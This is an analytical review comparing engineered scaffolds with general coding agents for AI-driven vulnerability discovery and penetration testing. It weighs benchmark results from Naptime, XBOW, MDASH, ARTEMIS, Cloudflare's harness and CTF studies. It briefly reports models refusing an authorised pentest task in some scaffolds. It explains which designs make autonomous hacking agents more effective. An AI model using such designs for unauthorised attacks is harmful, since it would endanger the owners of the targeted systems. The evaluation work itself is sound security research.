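People who expect engineered scaffolds to keep their lead agree that models are improving fast, but they dispute that a scaffold mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses. They expect a better model to get more out of good tools, just as an expert gets more out of a debugger than a beginner does. They also think some work is too big for one agent. A large company has far more code than one agent can read, so something has to assign agents to different parts and track what remains. Whoever receives a report of a flaw also needs evidence independent of the agent that wrote it, because a confident but mistaken report can look the same as a correct one.

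Defenders of engineered scaffolds can concede that hints written into prompts lose their value, because their case rests on tools, the organisation of the work, and checking. If they are right, the scaffold advantage need not shrink with each generation of models, and it could grow on hard targets.

### Project Naptime

An early version of the argument about tools came from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. In June 2024 Glazunov and Brand (2024) presented Project Naptime, a scaffold they built partly because they thought existing tests understated what language models could do. One of these tests, Meta's CyberSecEval 2, gave a model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would exploit or crash it. The model had to reply with the input alone, without reasoning in writing, running the program or correcting a near miss.

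Naptime gave the model a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter and a debugger, with up to 16 steps per attempt. A separate controller checked whether the proposed input worked. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, with 20 attempts per model. The memory corruption scores are from a corrected version of the test, which removed an accidental shortcut that had made some tasks too easy.

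| Model | Buffer overflow, original prompt | Buffer overflow, Naptime | Memory corruption, original prompt | Memory corruption, Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

On buffer overflows, Naptime added 0.80 to GPT-4 Turbo's score but only 0.02 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The stronger Gemini model also gained far more than the weaker one. On memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo again gained more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the two Gemini models gained about the same. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability before it can fully benefit from an environment like Naptime. It has to request the right source code, write valid Python, run the program and report the result, and smaller models rarely do all of that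 without a mistake.

The original instructions for the buffer overflow tasks did not say that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Gemini 1.5 Pro had already scored 0.99 without it. At least in these tests, an explanation could do more for the weaker model, whereas tools did more for the stronger one. Defenders of engineered scaffolds would predict this pattern.

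Glazunov and Brand compared Naptime with a model that had no tools, so their experiment does not strictly measure a scaffold advantage. A general agent with a shell can now search source code, run Python and start a debugger, which gives it most of what distinguished Naptime. The experiment is good evidence that more capable models benefit more from tools, but it doesn't show that security companies will keep having better tools than everyone else.

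### XBOW's platform with newer models

XBOW sells automated penetration tests, in which a customer authorises an attack on its own systems to find weaknesses. Human testers use browsers and other graphical programs that are hard for language models to operate, so XBOW built replacements with simpler input and output. Its agents specialise in different classes of vulnerability, and a central coordinator directs what they examine next.

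In August 2025, XBOW replaced its mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models with GPT-5. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that success on the company's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%, and the median number of iterations needed to craft an exploit fell from 24 to 17. XBOW also repeated a run against live targets from HackerOne, where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. With GPT-5, the agent hacked nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

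XBOW changed the model but kept its platform fixed, so these figures measure the gain from the new model inside one scaffold, not the scaffold's advantage. The company reported no runs of the same models in a general agent, where GPT-5 might have produced the same 24-point gain.

De Moor and Ziegler offer OpenAI's tests as a substitute for the missing runs. OpenAI had found that GPT-5 did about as well as its predecessor o3 on CTF tasks, and that neither model could complete OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. A gain of roughly zero in OpenAI's setup and a large gain in XBOW's would mean that the scaffold advantage had grown. But OpenAI used different tasks and compared GPT-5 with o3, not with the Sonnet and Gemini combination. XBOW also attributes the gain partly to GPT-5's ability to write long, correct sequences of shell commands that combined exploration with the next step of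 an attack. That skill would help any agent that has a shell, so this explanation also supports the view that engineered systems lose their advantage.

Advances in models didn't always help XBOW's platform. Early reasoning models made its agents worse because they reasoned about things they needed to find out by exploring. DeepSeek R1 once reasoned for many minutes before sending a single request to a website, then wrote an elaborate exploit in which all the site's addresses were wrong.

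XBOW's tests of 2026 models have the same design as its GPT-5 tests. In April, Ziegler (2026) reported in *GPT-5.5* that GPT-5 missed 40% of the known vulnerabilities in a benchmark of real applications, Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. (These figures are separate from the earlier series, in which GPT-5 missed 21%.) GPT-5.5 did better without the applications' source code than GPT-5 did with it. With the source code, GPT-5.5 did so well that Ziegler considers that version of the benchmark no longer useful.

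XBOW came closest to the right experiment when it tried Mythos Preview both inside Claude Code and inside its own agents. However, *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) gives no scores comparing the two setups. Inside XBOW's agents, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models had the source code.

Ziegler calls a model "a brain without a body" and argues that XBOW supplies the body. The evidence is a test in which XBOW took away either the source code or access to the running website. Performance fell more without the website, even though every vulnerability in the benchmark was visible in the code. This shows that an agent needs to interact with its target, but a general agent with a shell and a browser can also do that. Losing the website also reduced performance less for Mythos Preview than for other models, although the argument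 about tools would suggest that a stronger model depends more on such access.

A scaffold that suits one model may also need work before it suits the next. Anthropic warned users of Claude Opus 4.7 that the model takes instructions more literally than earlier ones, and that they should adjust their prompts and harnesses. XBOW found that the same model differed enough from its predecessor to need a somewhat different approach (Ziegler, 2026, *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals*). An engineered scaffold can keep its advantage through such changes only if someone maintains it.

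### Microsoft's pipeline on CyberGym

Microsoft changed the scaffold and kept the models, the reverse of what XBOW did. Its system, codenamed MDASH, uses more than 100 specialised agents to look for flaws in source code. They map where an attacker could get in, scan for suspicious code, argue for and against each finding, merge duplicates and try to build an input that triggers the flaw.

Microsoft engineers can also add plugins with facts about the company's private code. One plugin constructs log files in the exact format that a Windows component expects, which lets the agents prove flaws they could otherwise only suspect. Such plugins are good evidence against the claim that training makes security knowledge in scaffolds unnecessary, because a public model can't learn unpublished code. A general agent could still read the same information if Microsoft put it in the agent's container, so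 the advantage may come from having the information rather than from a particular design.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that MDASH, using generally available models, scored 88.45% on CyberGym in May. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Beats Anthropic and OpenAI on Key Cybersecurity Test* lists Mythos Preview at 83.1% and GPT-5.5 at 81.8%. If none of the models in MDASH could have beaten Mythos Preview in a general agent, the pipeline must have added at least five points to what the best of them would have scored alone.

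A month later, Microsoft had rebuilt the pipeline, with the largest gains in the stages that prepare and scan the code. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) reports that the rebuilt pipeline scored 96.5% on the same benchmark with the same models. That score counts any crash, even one caused by a flaw other than the intended one. If the earlier score of 88.45% counted only intended flaws, part of the rise comes from the looser rule.

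Microsoft then tried newer models on the 52 tasks that the rebuilt system had failed. They solved between 19 and 23, depending on the combination of models. That would bring the total to about 98% if the newer models could also solve every task that the older ones had. The newer models helped most by describing suspected flaws more precisely, so that later stages could test them. Microsoft concludes that improvements in models and scaffolds complement each other. That is plausible, but the older models might also have solved some of the 52 on a second try.

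By August, the gap on CyberGym appeared to have widened. TrendAI (2026), a security vendor, led the scoreboard with about 97% and listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. Mythos 5 scored barely higher than Mythos Preview, while TrendAI's engineered system scored nine points higher than MDASH had in May. TrendAI reports that about 30% of its proofs involved no call to a language model, so other software produced a good part of its score.

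The scoring rules make this trend hard to trust. In *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026), the same Microsoft system has three scores:

- 96% if any crash counts
- 90.4% if at least one of its inputs must trigger a known flaw from the benchmark
- 86.3% if it must choose a single input for the known flaw

CyberGym introduced the last rule in July, between MDASH's first result and TrendAI's comparison. Microsoft's chart compares the 96% with rival scores of 83.2% to 85.6%, a lead of at least ten points. If those rivals had to choose a single input, Microsoft's lead over the best of them is less than one point.

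Suleyman and Gallot also describe MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a compact security model that Microsoft optimised together with its scaffold, much as Anthropic may train its models to work with Claude Code. The model is designed to handle up to 90% of MDASH's tasks, leaving the hardest to GPT-5.4. The system's any-crash score stayed at about 96%. Training seems to have reinforced the engineered scaffold here, though Microsoft hasn't shown how the small model would do without it.

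### ARTEMIS on a university network

The best evidence for organised coverage comes from a test on a real network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The university knew about the test, and its staff stood ready to stop anything harmful. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work.

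They also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. A supervisor keeps a long task list and notes, and starts helper agents when it finds something worth pursuing. For each helper, a separate module writes instructions suited to the task. Another module tries to reproduce every reported vulnerability before ARTEMIS submits it. When the supervisor judges its work finished, the scaffold summarises the work, clears the context and starts a new session. This lets ARTEMIS run for many hours.

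Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and seriousness, and added up the points. One version of ARTEMIS used several models in turn as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers. It made nine valid findings and scored 95.2. Only one professional scored higher, with 111.4. A version that used GPT-5 throughout scored 53.2 and outscored half of the professionals.

The GPT-5 version allows comparisons using the same model. CyAgent, in the table, is the single-agent scaffold that came with Cybench, a set of CTF tasks.

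| Scaffold with GPT-5 | Valid findings | Total score | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 10 hours counted |
| Codex | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | under 20 minutes |
| CyAgent | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | just under 2 hours |

ARTEMIS led Codex by 14.6 points, which is a scaffold advantage in the proper sense, except that the budgets were very unequal. Codex stopped on its own within 20 minutes. Keeping an agent working is a legitimate function of a scaffold, so the extra time is not a reason to dismiss the whole lead. But Lin and colleagues could have kept restarting Codex for ten hours with a note of what it had already found, and they did not test this. They also report only one run for each combination, and ARTEMIS had only two more valid findings than Codex.

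The comparison might also have favoured ARTEMIS because of how Lin and colleagues developed its scaffold. In an appendix, they compare the agent's approach with that of a strong professional on this network, and write that they based the design of the scaffold's second version on that analysis. If they scored that version, ARTEMIS benefited from lessons from the test network that Codex and CyAgent lacked.

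Two scaffolds built for security did worse than Codex with the same model. The model refused the task in MAPTA, as Sonnet 4 did in Claude Code, so those scores of zero reflect willingness in a given scaffold, not skill. Incalmo, which follows a rigid graph of tasks, stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing. This is close to direct evidence for general agents, because the same model produced results in a general agent and none in a security workflow. The evidence would be stronger if Incalmo had helped an earlier model on this kind of network.

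With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of Cybench tasks and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They had expected little gain on these tasks, because ARTEMIS adds planning and persistence, not security knowledge, and a CTF task on one machine needs little planning or persistence. The scaffold's advantage therefore appeared only on the large target, where there was much more to organise.

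Some events on the network support this explanation. One professional noticed a promising directory server, moved on to something else and never came back. ARTEMIS would have started a helper to examine the server while the supervisor continued, and it ran as many as eight helpers at once. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that humans had found and it had missed, it found each at least once. It evidently had the technical ability but had failed to recognise where to use it.

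ARTEMIS is also less of an alternative to general agents than the ranking suggests, because its helpers are modified copies of Codex. Lin and colleagues in effect put a manager and a checker around a general agent. This fits a weaker version of the argument, in which the layer that coordinates general agents may keep its advantage while the agents themselves need little security engineering.

### Cloudflare's eight-stage harness

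The web security company Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that a general coding agent is the wrong tool for this job. In Cloudflare's experience, such an agent produces findings but doesn't meaningfully cover a real codebase.

One reason engineered systems could keep their advantage is that a coding agent follows one hypothesis at a time and fills its context with the code it reads along the way. Cloudflare estimates that a single session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of what an attacker could target. By then the context is full, and the agent starts compressing its memory, which can discard earlier findings. The other reason is that a large codebase calls for pursuing many hypotheses about many components at once, which an agent working in a single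 stream can't do, however good its model is.

Cloudflare's harness has eight stages:

1. **Recon.** An agent and its helpers write a description of the repository, including where untrusted input enters, and draw up the first list of tasks.
2. **Hunt.** About fifty agents work at the same time, each looking for one class of attack in one area. They can compile and run code to test their suspicions.
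3. **Validate.** An independent agent tries to disprove each finding and can't submit findings of its own.
4. **Gapfill.** Areas that the hunters touched but did not examine thoroughly go back on the list.
5. **Dedupe.** Findings with the same underlying cause become one record.
6. **Trace.** For a flaw in shared code, agents check in every repository that uses it whether an attacker could reach it from outside.
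7. **Feedback.** Reachable flaws lead to new tasks in the affected repositories.
8. **Report.** An agent writes up each result in a fixed format.

Cloudflare's own estimate suggests how much coordination could help. If each session covers a thousandth of the code, 1,000 sessions that never overlap cover all of it. If the sessions choose their parts at random, the share covered after n sessions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% after 1,000 sessions and reaches 95% after about 3,000. Real agents would probably do worse than random, because Cloudflare found that the model drifts back to kinds of attack that have already worked. The gapfill stage exists to counter this. The argument is limited, though, because a very simple program that gives each agent a different file would remove most of the overlap.

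When Cloudflare ran other models in its harness, they found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview stood out for combining several minor flaws into one serious attack. This is some evidence that much of the coverage came from the harness, while the new model was better at combining what it found. But Cloudflare gives no counts, so readers can't compare how many valid flaws Mythos Preview found in the same repositories with a general agent and with the harness.

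It is also unclear which models failed in the general agent. Cloudflare first tried that approach in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. It does extend the conclusion to the new model, writing that it "stopped trying to make Mythos Preview do the wrong job". Even so, some of the experience behind its two reasons may come from weaker models with less room for context. (Cloudflare also had Mythos Preview help improve the harness.)

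Anthropic and Cloudflare disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic's researchers found serious bugs by running the same model in Claude Code with a very short prompt. Cloudflare objects to sending one agent through a whole repository, but Anthropic did not do that either. Its simple scaffold already has narrow tasks, parallel work and a separate check. Cloudflare adds instructions about which kind of attack to look for, a record of gaps, and tracing across repositories.

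The companies also had different aims. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could find serious flaws in important software, and a few dozen striking ones were enough to show that it could, however many it missed. Cloudflare has to defend its own code, where one overlooked flaw may be enough for an attacker, so it needs to know which areas no agent has examined. Both can be right, because a general agent can be sufficient for finding some serious bugs but inadequate for full coverage. They would disagree only if Anthropic held that its setup would match Cloudflare's harness on the same repositories with the same budget. That comparison would be worth running, with the number of distinct, confirmed flaws as the measure.

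### Why checking might last

*We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026) is XBOW's fullest case that architecture matters as much as the model. XBOW's agents are short-lived and have narrow objectives, so one agent's mistake does not carry over into the next. Conventional program logic confirms each vulnerability by testing whether the exploit works, rather than relying on the agent that proposed it. Cloudflare uses a second agent for confirmation and found that disagreement between two agents removed more noise than telling one to be careful.

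Checks may still be needed as models improve, even though better models will make fewer false reports. XBOW's tests of Mythos Preview suggest that judgement does not always improve along with hacking ability. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time when asked whether a given script was safe to run against a customer's site, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. It tended to apply the rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their intent. The much smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1%, though XBOW had tuned the prompts for it.

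A related problem arises when agents repair vulnerabilities. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports the results of a test of Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code by the security company Endor Labs. The model had improved on its predecessor, but although 87.2% of its results passed the functional tests, only 37.4% passed the security tests. Someone still had to read all the patches to learn which ones were secure.

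Checks can introduce errors. In ten of the 52 CyberGym tasks that MDASH failed, the validating agents had rejected a real flaw as a false alarm. Checks can also become inadequate as models improve. When XBOW switched to GPT-5, the model sometimes produced website exploits that XBOW's validator wrongly accepted, so the company had to improve the validator.

The evidence that independent checking helps is fairly strong, but it supports the case for engineered scaffolds less than their makers suggest. Running an exploit to see whether it works requires no elaborate architecture, and Mythos Preview already does it in a general agent. It is also easy to add a second copy of the model with instructions to be sceptical. Security engineering makes a clearer difference when success is hard to define, such as when a tool must decide whether an attacker could reach a flaw through several other programs.

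### Who makes the argument

Most of the people who defend engineered systems sell them. Ford (2026) writes in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* that model capability alone is "never the whole story." The post announces a new version of XBOW's product and promises customers that they won't have to keep up with changes in models. Microsoft offers MDASH to customers, and TrendAI sells security software. Cloudflare's interest is less direct, because its post promotes its protective services rather than the harness. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that vendors consistently got the best results by pairing models with experienced researchers, but many of those vendors have a reason to say so. Anthropic and OpenAI have the opposite interest, because they gain if customers believe that a model and its developer's own agent are enough.

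ARTEMIS comes from a university-led team that published its code. OpenAI supported the work with an unrestricted gift, and some of the researchers work at the AI security company Gray Swan AI. Still, Lin and colleagues reported the near-tie on Cybench even though it did not favour their own scaffold, which makes their result on the university network easier to believe.

The companies' commercial interests may affect which comparisons they publish, though this doesn't make their figures false. XBOW ran Mythos Preview both in Claude Code and in its own agents, and Cloudflare tried general coding agents before it built its harness. Both companies could measure the scaffold advantage directly, but neither published such a comparison.

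## The case that scaffolds now improve cost and consistency more than success

Supporters of general agents and of engineered scaffolds mostly argue about how many tasks an agent can solve. Others think the two kinds of agent are coming to solve the same tasks. They argue that a good enough model, given a few attempts, can solve in a simple loop whatever it could solve in an elaborate scaffold. The scaffold still affects how often an attempt succeeds, how much it costs and how long it takes.

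Proponents argue that a scaffold's planner and checker usually run on the same model as the agent they guide, so if the model doesn't recognise a kind of flaw, the planner probably won't either. But a model that can solve a task doesn't solve it every time. It may follow a false lead until its budget runs out, which the planner or checker can prevent. If this is right, the scaffold's advantage should fall towards zero at pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, but remain for single attempts.

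### Thirty web tasks, 19 solved

The main evidence is the CTF experiment by Bouchari and colleagues. They took 30 tasks from the XBOW benchmark, a public set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. The sample covers 14 classes of vulnerability, with 10 easy, 16 medium and 4 hard tasks. XBOW has not released official solutions, so the researchers solved all 30 tasks by hand to see where each agent went wrong.

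They ran three designs three times on each task: the Executor alone, the Executor with the Evaluator checking its actions, and the Executor and Evaluator with the Planner. They ran Claude Code once per task because their usage limit allowed only about three tasks a day. The table shows average steps, cost and time per attempt.

| Agent | Model | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved in all three runs | Successful runs | Steps | Cost | Time |
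|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | GPT-4.1 | 9 | not reported | not reported | 36.7 | $1.43 | 162 s |
| Executor | GPT-5 | 19 | 12 | 45 of 90 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| Executor and Evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 | 14 | 50 of 90 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 799 s |
| Planner, Executor and Evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 | 16 | 53 of 90 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 926 s |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | 19 | one run only | 19 of 30 | 45.5 | $1.26 | 285 s |

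The Executor solved 19 tasks with GPT-5, more than twice as many as with GPT-4.1. Adding the Evaluator and the Planner did not change that total, though the team did not test those designs with GPT-4.1, where they might have solved more tasks than the Executor alone.

With GPT-5, the extra roles made success more consistent. The Executor solved five of its 19 tasks only once in three runs, while the planner design had just one such task. The planner design also used 24% fewer steps and cost 34% less, but it took 2.7 times as long because the Planner and the Evaluator run on every task, even the easy ones.

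Most of the savings came from failed attempts. All three designs needed about 11 steps when they succeeded. On failed attempts, the Executor tended to keep trying plausible but irrelevant ideas, which the researchers call "scholar-like enumeration". In one failed run, it found a way past a website's input filter by step 31, never used it, and spent most of its remaining steps searching image files for the flag. The planner design gave up after about 40 steps on average once its plan had failed.

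Running the Executor more than once could also improve consistency. Three Executor runs cost $2.70 per task and solve 19 tasks between them, while one run of the planner design costs $0.59 per task and solves 17.7 on average. The planner design is much better value, but three Executors running in parallel would probably finish sooner. The consistency figures come from only 30 tasks, so the difference between 12 and 16 could be partly luck.

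The total of 19 also depended on the agents' tools. The Planner identified the right vulnerability in 23 tasks, but the agent failed to exploit it in four of them. These included the cross-site scripting tasks, in which an attacker gets a web page to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. Testing such an attack requires a browser, and none of the agents had one. A browser might therefore have raised the total, even though adding roles did not. The experiment supports the view that organising a model's work differently adds few new successes, but this finding doesn't extend to scaffolds that give the model new tools.

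### The tie with Claude Code on equal terms

Bouchari and colleagues report that Claude Code tied their best design, the planner design, at 19 tasks. Claude Code ran only once, while the planner design ran three times and was credited with every task it solved at least once. Since the planner design solved 19 different tasks across all three runs, Claude Code's single run did at least as well as any of them. The planner design averaged 17.7 tasks per run, and the Executor averaged 15. Under the same scoring, two more runs could have raised Claude Code's total but not lowered it.

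Claude Code therefore did slightly better than the reported tie suggests, but its different model or luck in a single run could easily account for a lead of 1.3 tasks. It also cost about twice as much per task as the planner design, but Anthropic and OpenAI charge different prices for their models, so the cost difference can't be attributed to the scaffold either. The result does show that a general product with no security engineering performed about as well as a purpose-built system. To compare the scaffolds themselves, the team would have needed to run Opus 4.5 in its own designs or GPT-5 in a general agent.

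Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran GPT-5 in Codex, a general agent, twice on all 104 XBOW tasks. They compared the results with published figures for MAPTA, a scaffold with separate agents for coordination, execution and validation. MAPTA had solved 80 tasks with GPT-5 in one pass, at about $0.21 per task. Codex solved 70 in each pass, at about $0.27 per task, and 81 in at least one of the two. A second Codex pass therefore eliminates MAPTA's lead of almost ten percentage points, but the two passes together cost about two and a half times as much as MAPTA's one.

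Both systems used the same model, and the results match what we would expect if the middle position were right. The comparison is imperfect because Dhakal and colleagues did not run MAPTA themselves. They also had to repair about 40 of the applications, so the two systems were tested on slightly different versions of the benchmark.

### When more structure gets in the way

Adding structure to a scaffold doesn't always save money. *Do Agent Architectures Matter for Crypto CTFs?* (Voet, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested five kinds of control flow on 74 cryptography tasks. Every run used GPT-5.2, the same tools, and a limit of 30 minutes and 30 turns. In the simplest flow, the model read the files and then had one chance to write a script to solve the task. It solved 22 tasks. With a ReAct loop, which let it see its errors and try again, it solved 26.

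More elaborate flows solved fewer tasks than ReAct. One that planned all its tool calls in advance solved 23, as did a search procedure that drew up three plans, ranked them and carried out the best. The search procedure ran out of time on 14 tasks, compared with five for ReAct. A flow that broke hard tasks into smaller ones solved 25, but used 93% more tokens than the simplest flow on the tasks it solved.

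The simplest flow failed 52 times, and Voet lists 33 coding errors, such as calls to functions that don't exist. An agent can usually fix such an error if it sees the error message, so a basic loop already provides most of the benefit. The extra planning took time the model needed for debugging. But each flow ran only once per task, so a range of 22 to 26 is too narrow to rank the five flows reliably. The thesis also covers only one model, so it can't show whether a weaker one would have gained more from planning.

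*The Agent Is Not the Scanner*, a security practitioner's blog post, compares weaker and stronger models with and without "skills", which are written instructions about what to look for, what counts as evidence and how to format the answer. The models had to name the vulnerability in 20 code snippets and were graded by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses flaws or reports false ones. Skills raised F1 by an average of 0.066 in the four weakest configurations and lowered it by an average of 0.038 in the three strongest. Across all 11 configurations, the correlation between a model's score without skills and its gain from them was −0.81.

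The practitioner argues that weak models needed the checklist, while strong ones already knew its contents and had more text to process. That is plausible, but the correlation probably exaggerates the effect. A model that does badly by chance in the first test will tend to do better in the next one, whatever instructions it gets. The 11 configurations are also only six models at different reasoning settings. GPT-5.4 nano gained from skills with reasoning off, low or high, but lost 0.06 at medium. It's hard to see why the model's ability would produce that pattern, so some of these differences must be noise.

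When the practitioner also gave the models access to scanners and other security tools, average F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The tools had nothing to act on in a code snippet, so their descriptions only took up space and attention. On live CTF targets, however, the practitioner credits the same tools with solving the tasks. The practitioner now uses cheap models with skills for broad first searches and a strong model without skills for the final judgement of likely flaws. This arrangement is itself a scaffold, intended mainly to save money.

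Two other experiments found that security instructions can make capable models less successful and more expensive. Dhakal and colleagues gave Codex with GPT-5 two different security prompts. Over two passes, it solved 68 and 75 tasks with these prompts and 81 with its default prompt. Each pass also cost about $5 more with the security prompts. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) reports a similar result for Claude Code's built-in security review, which found 83 of 105 known vulnerabilities. Replacing the review's instructions with another prompt raised that to 93 and cut the cost by 37%, although this was a single run.

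But weak models don't benefit from every kind of structure. *More Is Not Always Better* found that, on general tasks, a small 8-billion-parameter model got worse with every component added to its best scaffold. A 70-billion-parameter model showed the opposite trend, but the full set of components still never beat the best smaller set. A checklist gives a weak model information it lacks, while planning and reflection give it extra work that it may do badly.

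### How small differences add up over many steps

Greater consistency reduces the need for repeat attempts, and in a long operation it can also decide whether the attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all work. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At 97% per step, that rises to 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. A scaffold that adds those seven percentage points to each step's reliability more than doubles the success rate, so it improves more than consistency.

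*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model can't correct its mistakes, it completes H steps with probability pᴴ. The longest task it can complete with success rate s is therefore H = ln s / ln p steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is about 7 steps at 90% reliability per step, 23 at 97% and 69 at 99%. Each additional percentage point of reliability adds more steps as the model gets closer to 100%.

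The same calculation applies to the 19 tasks that the GPT-5 designs solved. The Executor succeeded in 45 of 57 attempts at them, or 79%, and the planner design in 53 of 57, or 93%. If an operation consisted of ten such tasks chosen at random, with one attempt at each, the Executor would complete it about 9% of the time and the planner design about 48%, even though the two designs tie at pass@3.

An agent that could retry a failed step twice would do about equally well with either design, because both solved all of these tasks within three attempts. The objection therefore depends on whether an agent can tell that a step has failed and safely try again. In a CTF task it usually can, because nobody is watching and a missing flag shows that the attempt failed. On a defended network, a failed attempt may lock an account or alert the security staff.

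Real agents also depart from the formula, because they correct some of their own mistakes and because one bad decision can make all the later steps harder. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption but "not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that long runs tend to either go well or go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet predict which. A scaffold that prevents the occasional disastrous run could therefore help more than the formula implies, even if it barely improves the average step.

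An experiment with a chained attack supports the objection. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built PentestGPT v2, which estimates how hard each line of attack is and abandons those that look hopeless. It also stores passwords and other discoveries outside the model's context so that they aren't lost. The team started with GPT-5.2 in a basic shell loop and added one component at a time.

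| Scaffold | XBOW tasks solved | Machines compromised in a five-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| Basic shell loop | 54% | 2 |
| With security tools | 68% | 2 |
| With difficulty-based planning | 77% | 3 |
| With stored memory | 85% | 4 |

Tools gave the biggest gain on the short web tasks but none on the longer network operation, where the agent had to carry information from one machine to the next. Planning and memory doubled the number of machines it compromised there.

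The basic loop was a weak baseline, though. Dhakal and colleagues found that plain Codex with GPT-5.2 averaged 79.8% on the same XBOW tasks. PentestGPT v2 averaged 83%, and its 85% was the best of three trials. Its advantage over a good general agent was therefore about 3 points, compared with 31 over the basic loop. Deng and colleagues did not run Codex on the five-machine network, so the gain from two machines to four may also be much smaller against a better general agent.

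When the budget is fixed, lowering costs can also raise the success rate. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran several models in the same simple loop on the Cybench CTF tasks. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76% with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86% with a limit of $2.10. A scaffold that made each attempt cheaper would have let it solve more tasks within the lower limit. GPT-5.5 had less need for such savings because its successful attempts usually cost well under $0.80.

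### Whether better models bring the same savings

New models also improve cost and consistency, which the middle position assumes scaffolds will keep improving after they stop adding successes. When Dhakal and colleagues put newer models into plain Codex, with no added planner or evaluator, the number of XBOW tasks solved in both passes rose from 59 with GPT-5 to 74 with GPT-5.2 and 93 with GPT-5.5. The number solved in at least one pass rose more slowly, from 81 to 92 to 99. Of the tasks Codex solved at least once, it solved 94% in both passes with GPT-5.5, compared with 73% with GPT-5.

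Longer tasks show a similar trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability in a simple scaffold. This length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Mythos Preview then succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks estimated to take experts at least eight hours. AISI notes that better scaffolds and more tokens would raise scores further, so its figures don't rule out that scaffolds still give an advantage.

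Upgrading the model can also cut costs by more than the planner did. On the Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost 61% less than GPT-6 Astra's, according to the figures Zorz reports. The planner design cost 34% less than the Executor.

Failed attempts remain expensive, so scaffolds can still save money. In plain Codex with GPT-5.5, a successful attempt cost $0.44 on average and a failed one $3.47. The eight tasks that it failed in each pass used 40% of the money. With GPT-5, failures used 62% of a smaller total. Spending on failures still rose from about $17 per pass with GPT-5 to $28 with GPT-5.5, partly because the researchers had raised the spending limit from $0.75 to $5 per task. A scaffold that recognised hopeless tasks early could save much of this money, but it might also abandon some tasks that the model was about to solve.

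Outside security, consistency has improved much less. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months on general assistant and customer-service tasks, repeating each task five times. The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Codex results don't necessarily conflict with this, because GPT-5.5 solves almost every XBOW task, which leaves few on which its results could vary. The study also used only one scaffold for each set of tasks, so it shows that models could be more consistent but not that a scaffold can make them so.

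## Whether the gains come from security expertise or from more attempts and tools

An engineered scaffold can beat a general agent for several reasons. Its designers may have built in knowledge of hacking, such as an order of steps or descriptions of particular flaws. The scaffold may make more attempts, either one after another or with several agents at once. It may also give the model something the general agent lacks, such as a browser or the target's source code.

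The source of the lead affects what should happen to it as models improve. Sutton's bitter lesson counts against built-in human knowledge but not against repeated attempts and parallel search, which use more computation. If engineered scaffolds owe their lead to security expertise, general agents will probably win. If the lead comes from more attempts and tools, it could last, but it's hard to see why only security companies should have it, since anyone can start three copies of Codex or install a browser. A lead that disappears once the general agent gets as many attempts also doesn't count as a scaffold advantage.
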